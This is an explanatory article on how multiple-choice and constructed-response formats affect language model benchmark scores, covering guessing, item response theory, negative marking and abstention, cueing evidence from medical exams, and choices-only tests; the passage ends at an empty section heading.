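# Multiple-choice and constructed-response formats in language model benchmarks: guessing, cueing, ceilings and grading by models

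## The two kinds of test question and how their scores are read

A multiple-choice item is a question that a test taker answers by selecting one of several listed options. A constructed-response item is a question whose answer the test taker has to produce, sometimes as an essay but more often as a word, number or phrase. Educational testers have compared the two formats for about a century. Developers of language models (programs that generate text by predicting how a given text continues) face the same choice when they build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions used to score and rank models. Many of the best-known benchmarks use multiple choice. As the strongest models approach full marks on them, some researchers suspect that constructed responses would show differences between models that multiple choice hides. Most of the terms needed to test this suspicion come from educational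 testing.

### One question, two formats

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) print the same question in both formats in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, a paper that argues for reforming multiple-choice evaluation. The question text, or stem, is "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?" The multiple-choice item has the options fuel, energy, matter and electricity. "Energy" is the key, the option that counts as correct. The other three are distractors, wrong options meant to attract people who half understand the subject. Without the options, the same stem is a constructed-response item, and the test taker has to come up with "energy" unaided.

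The change alters the task for both the test taker and the grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer is correct. A test taker who cannot recall the word may recognise it in the list, and one who would have written "waves" learns from it that the examiner wanted a different answer. Testers call this influence cueing. It can also do harm, since a good distractor may draw a test taker away from an answer they would otherwise have given. The grader has no judgement to make when there are four options, but on a blank line test takers may write "energy transfer", "types of energy" or "waves", and the grader must decide whether each is correct.

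Some multiple-choice questions cannot be converted to constructed response. A stem that begins "Which of these best..." makes no sense without its options, and many other questions rely on the options to show how specific the answer should be. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had people check questions from two benchmarks and kept only those that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer. This removed more than half of the questions, and the rest leaned towards science and technical subjects. A fair comparison of formats therefore has to give the same test takers the same convertible questions in both forms, because comparing a full multiple-choice benchmark with its converted subset would mix a change of format with a change of content.

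### Why schools and developers chose multiple choice

Frederick Kelly, an educator in Kansas, introduced the format in his Kansas Silent Reading Test, which historians date variously to 1914, 1915 and 1916. Kelly had written his dissertation on the unreliability of teachers' marks, according to Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, and he also wanted to reduce the labour of giving and scoring tests. In one of his first items, pupils drew a line around the fruit with the thinner peeling, apples or oranges. (A child who had never seen either would get it right half the time.)

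Multiple-choice testing reached a large scale during the First World War, when American psychologists under Robert Yerkes built a group test for recruits, the Army Alpha. Most of its items were multiple-choice, though some parts asked for short constructed answers, such as the sum of 30 men and 7 men. By the end of the war the Army programme had examined 1,726,966 men. Clerks could score such papers quickly, and machines could score them even faster. In 1937 IBM began selling a machine that read pencil marks from answer sheets. *A Brief Recounting of the First Four Millennia of Testing* (2025) credits multiple-choice tests with an objectivity in scoring that the essays in college entrance examinations had lacked. This objectivity is limited to the marking, since two clerks with the same key reach the same total even if the questions are poor.

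Researchers in language processing first borrowed multiple-choice questions from human exams and usually had a model score each option separately. Work by Robinson and Wingate, which Balepur and colleagues date to 2023, showed that the question and all its options could go into a single prompt, which was easy to score and resembled a human exam. Companies then began to advertise their models with the results. Balepur and colleagues count multiple choice as 32 percent of the tasks in HELM, a broad suite of model tests, and 71 percent of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. They estimate, however, that only about 7 percent of what users ask a chatbot involves judging or comparing given answers.

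Cost was a major concern for Kelly and the Army, but it matters less now. Chandak and colleagues ran 17 models in both formats and found that free answers graded by a second model generally cost no more than multiple choice. The models wrote longer responses when given options. They typically tried to solve the question first and, if their answer was not on the list, started again or went through the options one by one.

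### How a language model takes the test

A researcher can give a model a multiple-choice item in several ways. The most common is to show the stem and all the options and have the model name a letter, often after some written reasoning. An older method, which Chandak and colleagues call multiple-choice cloze, shows only the stem. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so the researcher can compute how likely the model is to continue the stem with "fuel", "energy" and so on, and record the most likely option as its answer. The model writes nothing, so it can't reason in writing before answering. A stricter method presents the options one at a time, and the model gets the mark only if it accepts the key and rejects every distractor.

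For a constructed-response item, the model gets the stem and writes its own answer, and grading becomes the difficult part. The simplest grader is an exact-match program, which rejects "forms of energy" if the key is "energy". Rule-based software can do better in mathematics, where it can establish that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number. Two further methods use a model to grade answers in ordinary language. In answer matching, the grader is given the question, a reference answer (usually the old key) and the response, and decides whether the response means the same as the reference. In reference-free judging, the grader is given only the question and the response, and must determine whether the response is right.

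Matching an answer to a reference is usually easier than checking it directly, because the grader doesn't need to know the subject. Chandak and colleagues point out an exception. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, checking the drawing for a loop is easy, but deciding whether it shows the same network as a differently drawn reference can be very hard. Either kind of grader can make mistakes, and these affect the score along with the model's own.

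Three benchmarks that recur in the research on formats all began as multiple-choice tests. MMLU contains four-option questions across many academic subjects, some taken from human exams such as the American medical licensing exam. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options per question, with the additional distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. GPQA-Diamond is a small set of graduate-level science questions from a benchmark designed to avoid questions that a model could answer from the options alone. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark from 2025, mixes the two formats and uses a model to grade answers.

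### From marks to measurements

Results from either format can be put in a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, calls this table a response matrix. In the simplest case, each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one, and the average of a row gives the model's percent correct, the score that leaderboards report. The chapter's matrix for MMLU-Pro covers 48 models and 12,257 questions.

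The columns describe the questions. The share of test takers who miss an item is a rough measure of its difficulty. An item's discrimination is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test takers. Newsom (2025) gives a simple index of discrimination, the share of high scorers who got the item right minus the share of low scorers who did. If 80 percent of the top group and 30 percent of the bottom group succeed, the index is 0.5. If nearly everybody succeeds, the index must be close to zero, however well written the item is.

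Two further terms describe the test as a whole. The first is reliability, which *Understanding Reliability* (Traub and Rowley, 1991) describes as the relative consistency of test scores. Scores are reliable if they would be similar on another day, with another version of the test or with another grader. Short tests are less reliable. If a model answers 60 percent of such questions correctly in the long run, its score on a test of 126 questions has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so a three-point lead over another model is weak evidence of a real difference.

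Validity is the extent to which scores mean what their users take them to mean. A reading test may be perfectly reliable and still not measure reading, if pupils do well because they already knew the subject of the passage. Low reliability does limit validity, however, because a test's correlation with the outcome it is supposed to predict cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A reliability of 0.64, for example, caps that correlation at 0.8 (University of Delaware, *Overheads for Unit 3--Chapter 5 (Reliability)*). Messick (1991), in *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation*, treated the choice of format as a validity problem too, since scores from selecting answers and scores from producing them may not indicate the same trait.

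### The logistic curve

Percent correct depends on which questions happen to be on the test. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, tries to separate the test taker from the questions by giving each test taker an ability and each item a difficulty on the same scale. A common form of the model is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where P is the chance of a correct answer and a is the item's discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Above that point the chance climbs towards 1 and below it falls towards 0, and a larger a makes the climb steeper.

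| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success, a = 1 | Chance of success, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

In the middle column, raising ability from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the chance of success, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 7. The odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise by the same factor of 2.7 each time, from 1 to about 2.7 and from about 7.4 to about 20. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* derives that in the Rasch model, the version in which every item has a = 1, the ratio of two test takers' odds on an item is exp(ability 1 − ability 2). The item's difficulty cancels out, so one can compare two models on any set of suitable questions.

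Under the Rasch model, percent correct is also a complete summary of ability: once we know how many items a language model got right, knowing which ones adds nothing about its ability. Both properties depend on the data fitting the Rasch model. The data don't fit if one language model beats another on mathematics but loses to it on programming, because no single measure of ability can describe the two. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* reports that the Rasch model and the version with varying discrimination fit AI benchmark data well. Without a fitted model, percent correct can only rank language models by ability. A score of 90 is better than 80, but we can't conclude that the step from 80 to 90 equals the step from 50 to 60.

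The curve falls to zero for very weak test takers, which is wrong for multiple choice because blind guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. The expected score of a test taker who knows nothing is called the guessing floor. The three-parameter model adds a term for it (Iowa Reading Research Center, 2020).

### Level, spread and order

Chandak and colleagues defend a claim close to the one tested here, that multiple-choice ceilings hide differences between models and constructed responses reveal them. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the ceiling that they no longer separate the best models. Chandak and colleagues report that benchmarks that look nearly saturated show "substantial headroom" once models answer without options. On their filtered GPQA-Diamond questions, the scores of 2025 models fell by more than 20 percent, and the best model they evaluated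 scored 60 percent.

Headroom concerns the level of scores (how high they are). The claim is about differences between scores, which have both a spread (how far apart test takers are) and an order (who ranks above whom). Invented scores for three models show that level, spread and order can each change while the other two stay the same.

| Percent correct (invented) | Model A | Model B | Model C | What changed |
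|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 92 | 90 | 88 | |
| Constructed response, case 1 | 72 | 70 | 68 | Level |
| Constructed response, case 2 | 96 | 90 | 84 | Spread |
| Constructed response, case 3 | 88 | 90 | 92 | Order |

In the first case the test has 20 more points of room for future models, but A still leads B by two points and the present models are no easier to tell apart. Only the second case matches the claim, and only if the wider gaps exceed the measurement error. The third case would matter a great deal to somebody choosing a model, but it would not show that a ceiling had hidden anything. The order can also change because the two formats test different abilities, because the grader favours one model's style of answer, or by chance. Chandak and colleagues report changes of order as well as lower scores, but a change of order does not follow from lower scores and needs its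 own evidence.

Real changes of format will often change several of these at once, and the logistic curve gives a reason to expect this. Two models one unit of ability apart differ by 7 points on items that are easy for them and by 23 points on items that match their ability. Making a test harder can therefore bring scores down from the ceiling and widen the gaps between models without changing what the test measures. Harder multiple-choice questions would have the same effect, so a wider spread after the options are removed does not by itself show that constructed responses measure something multiple choice cannot.

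## Guessing and the floor under a multiple-choice score

The simplest model of guessing assumes that a test taker either knows an answer or has no idea. Suppose a language model knows the answers to a share q of the items and picks blindly among the m options on the rest. Each blind pick succeeds with probability c = 1/m, the guessing floor, so the expected score p is

p = q + (1 − q)c = c + (1 − c)q

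With four options, a model that knows 60 percent of the answers and guesses the rest should score 70 percent. Guessing raises the scores of weak test takers more than those of strong ones. It adds 20 points for a model that knows 20 percent of the answers, but 2.5 points for one that knows 90 percent. Guessing multiplies the expected gap between any two test takers by 1 − c, where c is the chance of a correct guess, but doesn't change their expected order. A 20-point difference in knowledge becomes 15 points with four options and 18 with ten.

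### Correcting for lucky answers

Testers have a formula for removing the lucky answers. A blind guesser on four-option items misses three for every one they hit, so W wrong answers suggest about W/3 lucky right ones. With R right answers and m options, the corrected score is

R − W/(m − 1)

A model with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones gets a corrected score of 70 − 10 = 60, the number of answers it knew. But the formula corrects only for average luck in guessing. If the model had guessed 12 of its 40 unknown items right instead of the expected 10, its corrected score would be 62.7.

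On most benchmarks every model answers every question, so W is the number of items minus R. The correction then multiplies both the gaps between models' scores and the random error in those gaps by 1/(1 − c). Corrected scores therefore rank the models in the same order as raw scores, and the correction doesn't make a small lead any more reliable.

### What guessing costs in precision

To see how much precision guessing destroys, compare two tests of n items that both try to estimate q. On a constructed-response test without lucky answers, the score has variance q(1 − q)/n. The multiple-choice score has variance p(1 − p)/n, and we have to divide this by (1 − c)², because a point of knowledge moves the score by only 1 − c points. Since 1 − p = (1 − c)(1 − q), the result simplifies to p(1 − q)/((1 − c)n). Information is the inverse of variance, so multiple choice keeps this share of the information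 in the constructed-response test:

(1 − c)q / p

The same share applies to a comparison of two test takers, as long as the gap between them is small and each answers a separate random sample of items.

| Share known (q) | Score, four options | Information kept | Score, ten options | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.38 | 28% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.60 | 55% | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 92.5% | 0.73 | 91% | 0.89 |

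A test that keeps 0.38 of the information needs about 2.7 times as many items to reach the same precision, and one that keeps 0.73 needs about 1.4 times as many. Blind guessing thus reduces precision more for weak test takers than for strong ones, so it can't be the main cause of a ceiling. If a model scores 92.5 percent because it knows 90 percent of the answers, it would still score 90 percent without the options, which is close to the top.

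Guessing also seems too weak to explain how far scores fell when Chandak and colleagues removed the options from GPQA-Diamond. The best model scored 60 percent without options. With four options, blind guessing on the questions it missed would have raised that to about 70 percent, and a drop from 70 to 60 is a fall of about 14 percent. The scores of 2025 models fell by more than 20 percent, which suggests that the options helped in other ways too.

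The table understates the effect of guessing when models are compared on the same items, as they usually are on a leaderboard. Suppose that model A knows 92 of 100 four-option answers and model B knows 90 of those 92. With constructed responses they disagree on two items, both in A's favour. With multiple choice, B's guesses cut A's advantage to 1.5 items on average, and independent guesses on the eight items that neither knows produce about three more disagreements, which favour either model at random. Separating A from B as reliably as before would take about four times as many items. If A knew only 22 answers and B knew 20 of those, there would be about 29 chance disagreements, and the test would need almost 28 times as many items. The effect is far larger for weak models, but guessing can also add a good deal of noise to close comparisons near the top.

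### The three-parameter curve

The three-parameter logistic model builds the floor into the curve for each item:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

As ability falls, P approaches c instead of zero, so statisticians call c the lower asymptote. The logistic part of the formula plays the role of q. When ability equals difficulty and c is 0.25, the chance of success is 62.5 percent, compared with 50 percent in the model without guessing. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives the slope of the curve at that point as a(1 − c)/4, so guessing again multiplies the effect of a small difference in ability by 1 − c. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) uses a formula for an item's information under this model that equals the information without guessing multiplied by (1 − c)q/p.

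This model lets researchers estimate c separately for each item instead of fixing it at 1/m, but they need many weak test takers to do so. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) explains that only low-ability test takers' answers to the item itself carry information about its floor, so adding other items to the test doesn't help. For items that more than about 90 percent of test takers get right, the paper recommends fixing c at 1/m or leaving it out.

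School testing can supply the data. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) draws on 13.88 million responses, about 2,860 per item. Benchmarks usually have thousands of items but only tens or hundreds of models. On a nearly saturated benchmark, most items are also above the 90 percent line. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) avoids the problem by setting c to one divided by the number of options for each set of questions.

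### Partial knowledge

Test takers often know something about an item without knowing the answer. If a student knows 60 of 100 four-option answers and can rule out two distractors on each of the others, they will get about half of the remaining 40 right and score about 80. The correction for guessing reduces this to 73.3, which is too high as a count of known answers, although it arguably gives fair credit for partial knowledge. Misconceptions can make the corrected score too low. A student who firmly believes a distractor is correct has no chance of getting the item right, well below the 25% floor for blind guessing, and the formula still deducts a third of a mark for a lucky guess elsewhere that the student never made.

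The next section gives evidence that medical students rarely guess blindly, and language models can often beat the floor from the options alone. The models' wrong answers also suggest that they don't guess blindly. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the probabilities that 189 models assigned to the options of 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. They fitted a statistical model in which every option has its own curve, so that a distractor can attract middling test takers more than weaker or stronger ones. Taking account of which distractor a model chose increased the information per item by 101 percent, and abilities estimated from wrong answers alone had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the estimates from all the data. Models that guessed blindly whenever they didn't know the answer would not show this pattern, because their choice of distractor would be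 unrelated to ability.

Two features of the study limit what we can infer about today's best models. The 189 models ranged from ones with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to large recent systems such as DeepSeek-V4 Pro, and patterns across such a wide range may be much weaker among a few strong models. The researchers also turned off written reasoning and read the probabilities from the first word of the answer. Models that reason at length may eliminate options more thoroughly, or find the answer without needing to eliminate any.

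Fei and colleagues allowed for something close to blind guessing. Their statistical model includes a fallback for hard items, in which a language model favours certain positions in the list whatever the options contain. A language model that always falls back on C will still get about a quarter of those items right if the correct answers are spread evenly over four positions. Removing the fallback lowered the statistical model's accuracy in predicting right and wrong answers only from 83.95 to 83.80 percent, though a separate term for position preferences remained and may have captured some of the same effect.

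Right-or-wrong marking also hides partial knowledge. If a model gives the key a probability of 40 percent and each of three distractors 20 percent, it picks the key and earns the full mark. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, compared 22 models listed on two MMLU leaderboards. The models' average probability for the key was consistently lower than their accuracy, whether the researchers scored each model's most probable option or used the accuracy recorded on the other leaderboard. Part of a multiple-choice score therefore reflects only a preference for the right option.

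Their results also show that some items barely separate models when few models can answer them. In high school mathematics, where the typical item was far too hard for the average model in the sample, 121 of 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero. Most of these data came from models that had to choose an answer without first working through the problem, so we can infer little about models allowed to do so.

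### What a fitted floor means for a language model

Models don't simply know or guess, so a fitted c is a poor measure of how often they guess. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found higher values of c on the multiple-choice benchmarks ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU, and read some unusually high ones as possible signs that test questions had leaked into training data. But they had only 12 right-or-wrong answers per item, one from each model, and only some of the models were weak, which is too little data to estimate any one item's floor with much confidence.

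Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) had data from more than 3,000 models, but in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* they still warn against calling c a guessing rate. A weak model may get an item right because it has memorised the item, because it favours certain answers, or because of how the prompt is worded. Including c improved ability estimates on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, where the average error fell from 0.078 to 0.064 in the most precise version of the test. The results on four other benchmarks were mixed.

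Free-answer mathematics problems have no options to guess from, so they help check whether the floor parameter c measures only guessing. Dhar and colleagues fitted the three-parameter model to about a hundred models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and on a multilingual version of MMLU. Items with the highest estimated floors in one language tended to have high floors in the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 in mathematics and 0.36 on MMLU. The floors in mathematics were probably close to zero, but the correlation across languages suggests that c reflects something besides lucky guesses among the options, perhaps that some problems are familiar even to weak models.

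### Penalties for wrong answers

An examiner can also try to discourage guessing with negative marking, where a wrong answer loses marks and a blank does not. If the penalty is 1/(m − 1) of a mark, the correction for guessing becomes a rule that test takers know in advance, and a blind guess gains nothing on average. With four options, a blind guess gains one mark a quarter of the time and loses a third of a mark otherwise. The SAT, an American college admissions test, used this rule until 2016, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question.

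The rule makes only blind guesses neutral. A student who can rule out one of four options should answer, because a guess among the remaining three gains a ninth of a mark on average. But the guess loses marks two times out of three, so a risk-averse student may prefer to leave the item blank. Over 40 such items, a student who guesses would outscore an equally knowledgeable one who leaves them blank by 4.4 marks on average. Negative marking can therefore make scores depend partly on students' attitudes to risk.

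Balepur and colleagues say that human tests rarely penalize wrong guesses, partly because the penalties may cause students stress. They don't think this objection applies to language models. They also suggest two alternatives that reward partial knowledge more directly. In probability scoring, the test taker states a confidence for every option. In elimination scoring, the test taker crosses out wrong options one by one until unsure.

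### Rewarding "I don't know"

Ordinary accuracy scoring rewards guessing over abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a blind guess on MMLU scores 0.25 on average and an abstention scores zero, so a developer who trains for the leaderboard score trains the model to guess. Constructed-response benchmarks create the same incentive, although a wild guess is seldom correct.

A larger penalty for wrong answers raises the confidence a test-taker needs before answering. If a wrong answer loses L points, a right one earns 1 and a blank earns 0, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). Examiners usually tell students the scoring rule so that they can work out when to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes similarly giving models a confidence target in the prompt, and argues for building such targets into benchmarks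 that developers already use.

Researchers have since tried several versions, with widely differing thresholds. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of scoring schemes for multiple choice, gives models the traditional rule with a penalty of 1/(m − 1). *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests openly available models with penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points. *I-CALM* (2026) gives models a partial reward for abstaining, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rule with an adjustable threshold both to train a model and to score it on short factual questions.

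| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Negative marking, four options | 1 | −1/3 | 0 | 25% |
| *I-CALM* | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% |
| *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, middle penalty | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, one setting | 0.15 | −0.85 | 0 | 85% |

A model can follow such a rule only if it can estimate its own chance of being right fairly well and acts on that estimate. It may say "I don't know" more often when the prompt mentions a penalty and still miss the threshold by a wide margin, the distinction drawn in the title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Models also differ in how readily they abstain without a rule. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) let models abstain freely on 1,000 questions and used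 their confidence to estimate the threshold each seemed to apply. Such a threshold can affect scores much as risk aversion affects students' scores, even if the model has nothing like a fear of losing marks.

Some evaluators deliberately withhold the scoring rule from the systems they test. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems that look up documents before answering, and deducts four points for each wrong answer without disclosing the penalty. This is useful to a buyer who wants to know how a product behaves as sold. It is less suitable for comparing knowledge, because a system that answers every question may score lower than one trained to be cautious, even if it has as much knowledge.

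When models can abstain, correcting for guessing can change their ranking. Suppose model X answers all 100 four-option items and gets 70 right, while model Y answers 76 and gets 66 right. X has the higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses a third of a point, X scores 60 and Y scores 62.7. If both models either knew each answer or guessed blindly, Y would know more. If they had partial knowledge, their scores would also depend on how willing they were to answer when unsure. A comparison of multiple-choice and constructed-response formats should therefore treat blanks the same way in both, because otherwise differences in caution may be mistaken for differences in knowledge.

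## What the answer options give away to people and to models

Answer options can help a test taker who doesn't know the answer do better than blind guessing. The most familiar help is recognition: a student who can't recall the name of a disease may know it on sight. Elimination takes more work, since the student has to find something wrong with every distractor. In mathematics, students can often work backwards from the options. If a question asks which whole number x makes x³ + x equal to 30, and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, a student can try each one instead of solving the equation and find that 3 works, because 27 + 3 = 30. The options also show what kind of answer the examiner wants, such as a drug rather than a dose.

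All such help is positive cueing. The harm done by a tempting distractor is negative cueing.

### How much the options help students

Lambert Schuwirth and colleagues compared the two formats in 1996, using medical tests with matched content. The multiple-choice items were modestly but consistently easier, according to the review of earlier research in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023). The review also cites the study among those that found negative cueing, where some items were harder with options than without.

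The simplest way to count cueing is to give the same students every question in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. In the Netherlands, van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023) did this with 375 medical students in two courses, in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*. They counted positive cueing when a student got the multiple-choice version right and the short-answer version wrong, and negative cueing when the reverse happened. A student's multiple-choice score minus their short-answer score therefore equals the rate of positive cueing minus the rate of negative cueing. A 5-point gap could come from 5 percent positive cueing and no negative cueing, or from 20 percent positive and 15 percent negative.

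Among students who took the short-answer version first, the median rate of positive cueing was about 20 percent of questions in both courses, and the median rate of negative cueing was about 4 percent. Lucky guesses, which the researchers could not separate out, must account for some of the positive cueing but are unlikely to explain all of it. In the second-year course, where every question had four options, these students missed 48.4 percent of the short-answer questions. If they had guessed blindly on all of those in the multiple-choice version, they would have gone from wrong to right on 12 percent of the questions.

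A weakness of the design is that students answered the same questions twice, which mixes the effect of the format with the effect of seeing a question a second time. First-years in the other half, who took the multiple-choice version first, scored 72.3 percent on the short answers, against 57.0 percent for those who had not yet seen any options. The higher-scoring group presumably remembered the options. The effect was smaller in the other direction. Students who had already tried the short-answer version scored about 2 to 4 points higher on multiple choice than those who had not.

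### The experiment at the National Board of Medical Examiners

Mee and colleagues avoided the problem by never showing anyone the same item twice. Most of them work at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which writes exams for American medical students and doctors. They took 100 multiple-choice items that had already been used in the national licensing exam and made a short-answer version of each. They deleted the options and adjusted the last line, so that "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis" became "what is the most likely diagnosis", but kept the description of the patient the same. From August 2018 to July 2019, every student who sat the board's internal medicine exam also answered four of these items, two in each format, assigned at random. Short answers could be up to 60 characters long. The exam usually counted towards the students' grades, so they had good reason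 to try. An average of 176 students answered each short-answer item.

Three physicians read a sample of the short answers and discarded 29 of the 100 items as too ambiguous to mark fairly. A typical one was about the best next step in diagnosis. Its five options were all laboratory tests, so students who saw them knew to choose a test, but many other steps are defensible without the list. All of these items had passed professional editing and trials as multiple-choice questions, and nobody had noticed how much they depended on their options. Discarding them was necessary, but it removed many of the items on which the options gave the most help of this kind.

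On the remaining 71 items, the average proportion of correct answers was 0.80 with options and 0.65 without. The gap can also be expressed as a recovery rate, the share of answers missed without options that are correct with them. Here the rate is 15 of 35 percentage points. The Dutch figures in the table compare different groups of students, each in the format it saw first. The recovery rates are net, because negative cueing cancels some of the positive cueing.

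| Test | Right without options | Right with options | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mee and colleagues, 71 items | 65% | 80% | 43% |
| van Wijk and colleagues, first-year course | 57.0% | 71.2% | 33% |
| van Wijk and colleagues, second-year course | 51.6% | 70.0% | 38% |

If all students who didn't know an answer picked blindly, the recovery rate would be 25 percent with four options and 20 percent with five. Blind guessing probably contributed far less than that in the American experiment. Blind guessers choose the key about as often as any one distractor, so the share of students who choose the least popular distractor is a rough upper limit on the share who choose the key by luck. That share averaged 1 percent on these items, so blind guessing accounts for at most about one of the 15 points. Students who didn't know the answer nearly always knew enough to avoid at least one option.

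The options helped more on some items than on others. Item difficulties in the two formats correlated at only 0.64, and four items that were fairly hard with options became very hard without them. One of the four asked for the next step in diagnosis, and the correct answer was that no further testing was needed, which few people think of unless they see it listed. For the other three, the researchers found no sign in the students' answers that the questions were unclear. Many of the wrong answers were variations on the distractors from the multiple-choice version, which suggests that the people who wrote the distractors had a good idea of what students get wrong.

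Thirteen items were easier without options. Testers have usually blamed negative cueing on a single very attractive distractor, but nobody had tested this explanation. Mee and colleagues compared how many students chose the most popular distractor on these items and on the rest, and found no significant difference (p = 0.173). With only 13 items, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some of the 13 may also have looked easier without options by chance. With about 176 students per item in each format, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of roughly 5 percentage points, and an item that is equally hard in both formats will look easier without options about half the time.

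The paper concludes that the formats "measure very similar constructs on somewhat different scales", partly because the two versions of the items separated strong from weak students about equally well. The size of the score gap doesn't show whether the formats measure the same thing, because students would rank the same in both if the options had raised every score by about 15 points.

### A meta-analysis of two or three studies

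*Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to pool the evidence. Its estimate of the gap is −0.86 (95 percent confidence interval −1.01 to −0.70), expressed as a standardised difference, which is the difference between the average scores on the two formats divided by the standard deviation of students' scores. An average short-answer score would therefore be well below average among the multiple-choice scores.

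This estimate comes from five groups of students in only two studies, including the Dutch study. The first pooled estimate, from six groups in three studies, was −0.52, with an interval from −1.34 to 0.30, which includes zero. Sher and colleagues then removed a study by Dhok and colleagues as an outlier because its students had scored one standard deviation higher on the short answers.

The investigators in that study marked the short answers by hand, which may have made the marking generous, so there is reason to distrust its result. The other five groups agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because three come from one study and two from the other. The randomised experiment at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which is not in the pool, remains the better evidence that options raise scores.

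### Answering without the question

Researchers can also give a language model only the options, without the stem. If the options give nothing away, the model's accuracy on them alone (choices-only accuracy) should equal the guessing floor. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the key from the options of some items, then tested it on other items. It reached 39 percent on MMLU, where chance is 25 percent, and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10 percent.

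The last column of the table applies the correction for guessing, so that benchmarks with different numbers of options can be compared.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the distractors | Chance | Options only | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | People | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | People with help from models | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | Largely GPT-4 Turbo | 10% | 41% | 34% |
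| GoldenSwag | Models | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by models make the problem worse. The figures are consistent with this, although these benchmarks also differ in subject and in how their makers selected the items. Some of the clues are obvious. In a biology question about what bacterial cells lack, the correct answer lists six cell components and every other option lists three. In a chemistry question about the entropy of a gas, nine of the ten options have the unit J/K and the correct answer is 0 with no unit.

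The experiment shows that the wording of keys and distractors differs enough for a trained program to tell many of them apart. It doesn't show that a model taking the ordinary test does so. Qwen3-4B was trained on labelled items from the same benchmark. Before that training, it scored 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and its later success depended on patterns that other models may never have learned. A model that can read the question also has a much better source of information and may not use the clues in the options. We can't measure a model's knowledge by subtracting the choices-only score from its ordinary score, because the model might have been able to answer the items with telltale options anyway.

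A test taker looking for the odd one out would have answered the chemistry question correctly, but Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, missed this clue. Given the stem and all ten options, it calculated an entropy change of about 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2. The correct answer was zero because the question asked for the total change, and in a reversible expansion the surroundings lose the entropy that the gas gains.

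A contrast set checks more systematically whether models ignore the question. It consists of pairs of items with the same options but different correct answers. In one pair from Balepur and colleagues, the options are "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks what increases moisture. A model that reads only the options will give the same answer to both and get one wrong. Balepur and Rudinger had used such pairs with commonsense questions in 2024, and found that shortcuts in the options did not explain any model's high rank.

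*It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on medical questions. The researchers built FreeMedQA, a benchmark that pairs multiple-choice questions with free-response versions, and gave it to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B-instruct. Without options, the models' scores fell by 39.43 percentage points on average and people's scores by 22.29. The researchers then masked more and more of each question stem. With the whole stem hidden, the models' free-response scores were close to zero, but their multiple-choice scores still averaged 6.70 points above chance, and GPT-4o got 37.34 percent of the multiple-choice questions right.

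A lead of 7 points over chance is small next to a fall of 39, so clues in the options alone explain little of the fall. Most of the help presumably came from reading the options together with the question. Vague stems and strict grading may also have lowered the free-response scores. All three models are now old, and the comparison with people is loose because a test taker who starts with a higher score can lose more points. Newer medical evaluations still use multiple choice. *From Small to Large* (2026), which tests twelve models on medical questions, adds a version without options but keeps the multiple-choice scores as its main result so that they can be compared with earlier work.

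### Models that reason about the options

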